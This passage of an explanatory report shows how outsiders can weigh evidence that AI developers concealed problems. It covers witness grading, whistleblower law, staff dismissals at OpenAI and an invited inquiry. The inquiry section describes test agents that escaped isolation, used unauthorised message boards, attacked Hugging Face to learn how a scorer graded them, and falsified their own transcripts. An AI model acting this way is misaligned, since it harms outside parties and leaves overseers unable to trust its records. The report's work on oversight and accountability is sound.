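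Other problems push the estimate up. If one team searches wikis while another searches link shorteners, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. False finds also raise it, because a site that one team wrongly attributes to the agents will usually be missing from the other team's list. If team A in the invented example added 4 false sites and team B added 5, with none in common, the estimate would rise from 20 to about 36. The teams also need to agree on what counts as one site, since six of the affected wikis have the same host.

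Yoon's 18 sites and Von Arx's 23 would give an estimated total of about 41 if ten sites were on both lists, and 69 if only six were. But Von Arx described her 23 as a tally of credible finds, which may include other people's discoveries. If it includes all of Yoon's, the overlap, m, is 18 and the formula gives a total of 23, even if more sites remain to be found. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

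## What insiders say and how to weigh it

The agents' messages on public wikis show what the agents did, but little about what OpenAI's managers knew or decided. Outsiders usually need somebody who was there to establish that a developer chose not to disclose something or suppressed inquiry. Such people tend to speak anonymously, like those who told Reuters about resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation of the wiki agents. Readers then have to judge the account without being able to identify or question the person who gave it.

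### Questions to ask about a witness

In the Larkspur example, a newspaper now quotes an employee who says that a manager ordered staff never to mention the university's archive. The university should first find out how she knows. If she was at the meeting where the manager gave the order, she can testify to the order itself. If a colleague told her about it, she is repeating the colleague's account, even if she is honest. Newspapers may call her one of the "people familiar with the matter" in either case, so a more specific phrase such as "who attended the meeting" is worth looking for.

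A witness can also know about one level of a claim but not another. An engineer who read the alert on 10 March can give excellent evidence that somebody at Larkspur knew, but she may not know why nobody told the university.

Detail counts in a witness's favour when somebody could check it. If she says that the manager gave the order on 12 March and closed ticket 4417 the same afternoon, Larkspur could refute a false claim with a calendar and a ticket log, so a liar would be taking a risk. She would take no such risk by saying that management buried the matter, because nobody can test that statement. Vivid detail that nobody can check, such as the manager's tone of voice, adds little.

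A reader should also consider what an insider gains or loses by talking. An employee who risks her job to talk probably believes what she says, though she may still be mistaken. One whom Larkspur has just dismissed may want revenge, but she may also be the first person who can talk without risking her job. Larkspur's spokesman has a salary at stake too, so a reader who discounts her account because of her motives should discount his denial for the same reason.

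A genuine message in which the manager gives the order would be stronger evidence than several people's memories of it. But a document only proves that someone wrote certain words, not that everyone on the distribution list read them. A newspaper that has seen the message has better evidence than one that has only heard a source describe it.

### Grading the source and the information separately

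The Admiralty Code is a standard way for intelligence services to record such judgements. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. British naval intelligence developed the code around the Second World War, and NATO forces later adopted it.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
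| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

The two grades are separate because a reliable person can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can hand over a genuine contract. But people find it hard to assign them independently. Research for the US Army in the 1960s found that analysts mostly gave matching pairs, such as B2, as if they had based the number on the letter.

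An F means that the reader has no basis for judging the source, not that the source is the least reliable. This is the normal position with an anonymous source. The reporter may have known the source for years and privately grade her B, in which case the reader is relying on the reporter. A source's grade can also vary with the subject. Larkspur's press office may deserve an A on release dates and a D on why somebody left the company.

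### When four sources count as one

Information is rated 1 only if independent sources confirm it. Suppose four Larkspur employees tell the newspaper that the manager gave the order. Each would say so with a probability of 80 per cent if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. One such account has a likelihood ratio of 4, and four independent accounts have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256.

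If all four heard about the order from the same colleague, however, they can only be right if he was, and together they are worth one witness with a ratio of 4. A reader usually doesn't know which of these is the case. Let s be the chance that the four share a single origin. The ratio for their combined testimony is then:

[s × 0.8 + (1 − s) × 0.8⁴] / [s × 0.2 + (1 − s) × 0.2⁴]

The last column of the table starts from a 10 per cent probability that the manager gave the order.

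| Chance of a single origin (s) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 | 97% |
| 10% | 21 | 70% |
| 30% | 8.6 | 49% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

Even a 10 per cent chance that four witnesses' accounts share a single origin removes most of the value of having four. Four people will rarely invent the same story separately, but one false rumour can easily reach all of them. So if the story is false, a rumour is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement. A reporter can reduce this risk by finding people in different departments who each saw something for themselves.

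Published accounts can share an origin too, like the articles that retold Mills's report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 about its staff's warnings. According to the letter, two employees told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter cites the New York Times for this, so it adds no new witness.

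### Reading a denial

A reader can mark which of a claim's five levels a company has denied, admitted or not mentioned. Leaving a level out is not the same as admitting it, since spokespeople answer briefly and lawyers cut their drafts. But denying one level should not count as denying the others.

Companies sometimes deny something stronger than the allegation, as OpenAI did over its exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety there, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, reconstructs what followed. In May he disclosed that by refusing he had given up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May Kelsey Piper reported in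 Vox that the agreement permanently barred signers from criticising OpenAI or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested.

OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". But Piper had reported a threat, and a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Altman apologised for the clause, conceding that it existed and that the company was responsible for it. He denied only that he had known about it.

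Within days, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI these powers over former employees' equity and were signed by senior leaders, including Altman. His signature proves that he approved the terms, though he could have done so without reading them, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers give them. Even if he didn't read them, the documents contradict any suggestion that the clause was added without the leadership's approval.

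The agreements also prove deliberate concealment, which is usually the hardest kind of claim to prove. They contain a written clause forbidding people to mention the contract, and its obvious purpose is to stop others from finding out. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. If so, hundreds of people kept the secret, and it came out through a man who had refused to sign.

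### Reports that OpenAI partly or wholly confirmed

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it launched that May, into one week. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team confirmed the one-week schedule and said that this was not the best way to do it, but maintained that the team had completed the tests. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

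After these replies, the claim about the schedule deserved a 1 on the Admiralty scale because people on both sides of the dispute agreed on it. The claim that the tests were inadequate was still a 3. The spokeswoman's denial does not conflict with the schedule, since OpenAI decides how long its own process should take.

In April 2025, the Financial Times similarly reported that OpenAI had cut the testing of its main models from months to days. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the testing, one of whom had tested the o3 model. Testers said that in an earlier six-month period of testing, some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. AIWI writes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account.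 METR had tested OpenAI's models itself, so it had firsthand knowledge of its own deadlines, but not of those given to OpenAI's staff.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed the report's main point, and it scrapped the launch "citing safety concerns", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. A company is unlikely to invent a reason that makes its own product look dangerous, so this is strong evidence that the tests went badly, though outsiders still have only insiders' word for how badly.

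The leak was accurate, but it does not show that OpenAI was concealing the result. OpenAI may have been about to announce the cancellation anyway. An outsider can't tell how long it withheld the result, if it did, without knowing when the model failed.

### The story about Q*

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, who returned five days later. According to Điệp Anh's *Ba nhà nghiên cứu hàng đầu OpenAI đồng loạt từ chức*, the board said he had not been candid with the other directors, which had hindered them in their duties. On 22 November Reuters reported another possible reason. Two unnamed people said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and some staff connected it with a project called Q*. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter,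 and its reported authors did not respond to questions.

The story contains four claims: that Q* existed, that researchers wrote a letter about it, that the board received the letter, and that the letter contributed to Altman's removal. Altman seemed to concede the first when he later called the reports an "unfortunate leak". But The Verge soon quoted a person who said the board had never received such a letter and research progress had played no part in its decision. Because the sources on both sides were unnamed and no document was available, a careful reader would have graded the claim about Altman's removal F3 or F4.

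OpenAI published better evidence in March 2024, in a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had interviewed the former directors, among others, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. OpenAI's board had commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached this conclusion.

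The former directors, however, could contradict the summary if it was wrong. In May 2024 one of them, Helen Toner, gave her reasons in an interview. She said Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last complaint means that safety played some part in the dispute, but none of the three concerned Q*. AIWI also lists a 2025 Wall Street Journal account in which executives collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, with screenshots. All this fits the board's original explanation and makes the Q* letter an unlikely cause.

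Nobody has proved that the letter did not exist, but the story became stronger as people repeated it. In April 2024, Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* recalled claims that "Altman was fired over fears of" a powerful and secretive model, without mentioning the rest of the list or the law firm's findings.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

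A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

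OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Each describes a different reason for the firing. The table combines the Journal's account, Korbak's statements on X as reported in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, and what Balesni told Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

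| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
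| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

The three published a joint letter and share a grievance, so they are not independent witnesses to OpenAI's motives. But each knows firsthand what OpenAI told them, and the company could contradict their accounts by publishing the reasons it gave.

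Some of the facts behind the charge are undisputed. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, as well as on OpenAI's Slack. Wang admits opening the email. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its secrets. Federal prosecutors have charged a former engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He was arrested a few weeks before the Journal's article, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

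The disappearing messages look suspicious because they may have destroyed evidence of a leak, though they may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Innocent people may also use the setting, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If 90 per cent of leakers and 50 per cent of other safety researchers used it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which would raise an even chance of a leak to 64 per cent. If 80 per cent of the others used it, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the setting would be very weak evidence of a leak.

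OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. This leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but did not describe it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. OpenAI may be protecting trade secrets or the researchers' privacy, but outsiders cannot check an unspecified charge.

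The researchers' denials have gaps as well. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. But Balesni sent Greenblatt a proposal about keeping models' reasoning visible, after removing what he regarded as secret. He and OpenAI might agree on what he sent but disagree about whether it was confidential. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, but that denial doesn't cover what the three researchers told him.

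Whether OpenAI retaliated depends on whether it would have dismissed someone who broke the same rules but had never campaigned for safety. The three researchers had pressed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible and to let outsiders look, so the company had a possible motive. But its research leaders say publicly that they agree with the three about preserving the ability to monitor models. Balesni himself said on X that part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

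Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These cases suggest that OpenAI is strict about leaks if it also dismisses people from other departments for the same kind of breach. If it doesn't, they suggest that it treats its critics more harshly.

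In their letter of 29 October, Casar and his colleagues asked for some of the missing facts: what the three had shared, with whom, why that was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November. On the public evidence, an outsider can accept that at least one of the researchers used an unapproved channel, but has no good grounds to conclude that any of them leaked a secret or that OpenAI was punishing dissent.

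### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles dangerous capabilities. He also oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reproduces long passages from the essay.

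Robinson argues that AI companies need the safety practices of nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his main complaint as the company fixing problems only once they emerge.

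Robinson's access makes his essay good evidence of how OpenAI's safety work looked to someone near its centre. He also gains little by criticising a system he helped to build. Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", which is useful support because Achiam could judge from his own experience. OpenAI could weaken Robinson's point about expertise by naming employees with the background he never encountered.

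But Robinson accuses OpenAI of carelessness, which is different from concealing an incident or a failed test. A careless company may be open about its accidents, and the attack on Hugging Face, one of his main examples, had been public since July. His warning that a loss of control over AI could do more harm than a nuclear meltdown is a forecast, and his years of writing safety reports help less in judging it.

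Counting resignations is also a poor way to measure how worried staff are. Robinson writes that he is "joining a parade of former colleagues", and people who leave one after another have usually talked to each other and read each other's essays, so their decisions may not be independent. Employees who are satisfied with the company's safety work have little reason to publish essays explaining why they stay.

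### What keeps insiders quiet

Many dissatisfied employees do not publish essays. Confidentiality duties continue after a job ends. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI by refusing the exit agreement, but he pointed out that the confidentiality agreement he signed on joining still bound him. After the Vox articles, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from them. Anthropic made similar changes. These changes do not allow anyone to publish internal test results.

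Even without such clauses, staff who hold shares lose money if a scandal lowers the price, and those who are dismissed may lose shares that have not yet vested. Dismissal also tends to leave a dispute that outsiders cannot resolve. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

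Companies can also make anonymous sources easier to find. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI's security team tried to work out who could have known what was in news articles by feeding them into a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. After the October dismissals, Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, and his account is secondhand, but the dismissals probably did frighten some people.

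The insiders who talk are disproportionately people who have left, and their knowledge goes out of date. A lack of confirmation from current staff is therefore weak evidence against an accusation.

### What the law protects

The law could change this, and Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

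SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A Larkspur engineer who reported the loss of a river archive would probably not qualify on the second ground. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for going to a newspaper or to a group such as METR or Redwood. If the three OpenAI researchers wanted to rely on it, they would do better to cite what they told OpenAI's executives and board than what they told Greenblatt.

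SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised 13-page policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, but notes that it does not promise the monthly updates to whistleblowers that SB 53 requires. AIWI also warns that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal laws. This figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if 95 per cent of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up 95 per cent of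 retaliation cases even if every route were equally dangerous.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco could send it one, but European employment law would probably not stop her American employer from dismissing her.

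At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report breaches of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues write that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet illegal. The bill would help with this gap. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

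In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised more oversight of AI companies.

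Another federal proposal could remove some of the protection that employees in California have under SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, before Congress has passed a replacement. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a draft package would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The office of one of its sponsors said that the package would bring SB 53 under federal control.

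### A collection of whistleblower cases

AIWI has tried to collect what insiders have disclosed. Its *Case Studies* reports finding more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies, of which AIWI has published 22, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with mostly anonymous ones. AIWI used public information and invited the whistleblowers to review the drafts, but did not ask the companies for their side. Karl Koch, who helps to run AIWI, also co-wrote the two opinion articles on whistleblowing mentioned above, so these publications are not independent of one another.

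The collection is a useful guide to who said what. AIWI describes the sources for each anonymous case, from a single person to more than 30 xAI workers, who said users had asked the company's Grok chatbot for sexual material involving children. Some cases also have confirmation, as when Meta acknowledged that an internal document allowing its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children was genuine, and then revised it.

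AIWI's totals need more caution. Its summary attributes six of the 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the individual entries add up to seven and six. The entries include disputes about data centre financing and a Pentagon contract, which have little to do with concealed safety problems. A company may also appear often because more reporters cover it or its staff are more willing to talk, so the counts are not a ranking of companies by misconduct.

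AIWI also reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. But it found these cases through public records, where a complaint is more likely to appear if it had an effect. The collection would not include problems that a manager fixed after a private conversation or that a frightened employee never mentioned.

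## Investigations on the developer's terms

Insiders can report only what they saw, and some risk their jobs by doing so. A developer can settle more questions by inviting outsiders to read its records. But the developer usually decides which records they read, for how long, and what they may publish, which limits what their findings can prove.

### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work.

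Two METR researchers, Wijk and Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Greenblatt, describe their findings and the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to METR's edition of the report, Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so the three are better treated as one team than as two organisations that independently reached the same conclusions.

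The team reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It planned to spend two days at the company's offices, but OpenAI invited it back twice in August, which made six days in all. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the exercises themselves had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

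OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the investigation's scope and terms in general, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. For example, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

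Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, so the report opens with a statement that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators would have had to change this statement, which would have warned readers without revealing the secret. But the statement covers only information that mattered to their conclusions, which answer the seven questions. The missing details about training might matter a great deal to someone asking a different question, such as why the agents behaved this way.

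### What the investigators did not examine

The investigation's scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards and their compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

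They had previously described what an inquiry into such an incident could cover. Six of the seven questions closely match that description, but three of its topics are missing: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

All seven questions are about the agents. Even the one about concealment is about what the agents hid, not what the company hid. None covers when OpenAI's staff learned of the attack, whether anyone decided to keep quiet about it, or whether anyone discouraged inquiry. The report is therefore strong evidence for the first two levels of a claim, that the event happened and that OpenAI's systems caused it, but it provides almost no evidence on the other three. It comes closest in a footnote, where several OpenAI researchers say that the models had tended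 to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This shows what those researchers knew in August, but not when they found out.

Because of this scope, the investigators could answer every question correctly without learning of the German wiki. Agents made their last edits there on 1 and 2 July, within the dates OpenAI had set, but the inquiry was about Hugging Face and excluded similar incidents. Other researchers revealed the wiki nine days after the investigators' report came out.

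### How the evidence grew

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the main message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million board entries, most of which were fragments of files that agents had split up. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

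Before the second visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data because assembling the rest would take a long time. The investigators then tested the existing data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the data. Such a small sample is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent, which narrows the range to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The transcripts that OpenAI had selected therefore left out most of the attack.

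OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main board. This brought the investigators' total to about 1,300. They discovered only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published report would not have included this finding.

The investigators' right to describe the limits of their evidence probably helped them strengthen it. OpenAI could see in each draft which weaknesses the public would read about, and each time it invited the investigators back to address some of them. It would have had less reason to do so if it could have cut the section on limitations.

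### What a sample of 100 messages can show

With the larger set, the investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages. An AI tool traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. For six more it found a likely author but not the action, and for one it found no author. The investigators' itemised list adds up to 101, so one of these figures is slightly off. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. Because many transcripts were missing small pieces, they estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

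Suppose that a share p of all messages came from agents missing from the set. The chance that 100 random messages include none of theirs is:

(1 − p)^100

If p were 3 per cent, this chance would be about 5 per cent. So if a sample of 100 has no misses, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the missing share is below about 3 per cent. The investigators had one miss, so the chance to calculate is that of finding at most one:

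(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

If 4.7 per cent of all messages had no likely author, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing at most one of them. The sample therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a lower bound of just over 95 per cent for the share with a likely author. "Well over" is fair as a best estimate, since 99 of the 100 sampled messages had one, but the true share could be lower.

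A sample like this is good at detecting large gaps. Suppose a developer withheld the transcripts of 50 out of 1,200 agents, each of which had posted equally often. A random sample of 100 messages would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. If the developer withheld only one agent's transcript, the chance would drop to 8 per cent, and one might be all a developer needed to withhold to hide an embarrassing episode. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld a transcript, but the test could easily have missed one.

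No sample can reveal a source that the developer never handed over. If the agents had written another 50,000 messages on a second board that OpenAI did not mention, 100 messages drawn from the first board would look the same as if the second board did not exist. A sample of 100 or even 10,000 messages would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the existence of a second board, which means it would not be evidence either way.

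Records that refer to one another can help here. An agent that used two boards might mention both in its reasoning, so the investigators searched the transcripts for other channels. They found that agents had also communicated elsewhere in the same OpenAI software repository, through an outside service, and through datasets on Hugging Face. They judged that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the main board's name, so transcripts from agents that used only another channel were likely to be missing.

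In the Larkspur example, the university should therefore ask Larkspur for a list of every system that keeps logs before it asks for the logs. It should then check whether any system named in the logs it receives is missing from the list.

### Altered records and automated analysis

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command differed from the one the computer had run. The agents seem to have been preparing to fool the automated scorer, not people, and every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. But the investigators' search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to spot.

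The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI says it made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held the board. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and think significant tampering is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

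The investigators list several of the model's mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had deliberately misled them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

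They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. The searches don't provide independent evidence, because a bias in the model could affect all twelve. Manual spot checks reduced this risk. A second analysis with another developer's model would have reduced it further, though OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

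### What OpenAI attested

The investigators are careful to mark what they took on OpenAI's word, as the table shows.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | The investigators' analysis of the transcripts and the board |
| The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July | Attested, but Hugging Face gives the same date and the transcripts fit it |
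| The main board carried at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised messages in the repository | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators found plausible but did not examine carefully |
| The transcripts were unredacted | Attested, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction |
| Nothing critical was missing between 26 June and a wipe on 6 July | Attested, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe |
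| Agents first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June | Attested, and out of scope to check |
| The main model was for research and not intended for release | Attested |

The attack's end date is the best supported of the attested facts because Hugging Face has its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. The claim about the days before 6 July is much weaker because the investigators could have received the same evidence even if something embarrassing had happened then.

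Even so, these attestations are stronger evidence than a press statement. OpenAI made specific claims to named experts who were reading its data, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Those conversations could have exposed a false claim, or one of the nine might later have contradicted it.

### Whether the terms were worth accepting

Wijk and colleagues argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their findings support early involvement. OpenAI's understanding of the attack was still changing while they were there, so they could ask for data before the company had settled on an account of what had happened. But METR depends on good relations with developers, and a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers again. Wijk and colleagues admit that these concerns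 influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

They deserve credit for saying so, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been different. The pressure is stronger on wording and emphasis, which are matters of judgement, than on counts that OpenAI or Hugging Face could check. So readers can rely more on the figure of 700 agents than on the praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

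Some politicians wanted more than an invited inquiry could offer. Representative Greg Casar asked how often OpenAI's agents had exceeded their authority, which the investigators could not answer because other incidents were outside their scope. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which one of the senator's bills would require.

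Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like those on the wiki. He wanted legislators to expand the laws because "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

These criticisms are compatible with the case for early access, since a law could require companies to let investigators in within days and let the investigators choose the questions. The critics are right that under a voluntary system, outsiders can conduct only the inquiries that companies agree to. A developer with more to hide is less likely to invite investigators, so the invitation is some evidence that OpenAI had little to hide about the agents' behaviour in July. It provides almost no evidence about the subjects that the agreement excluded.

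### Four levels of audit

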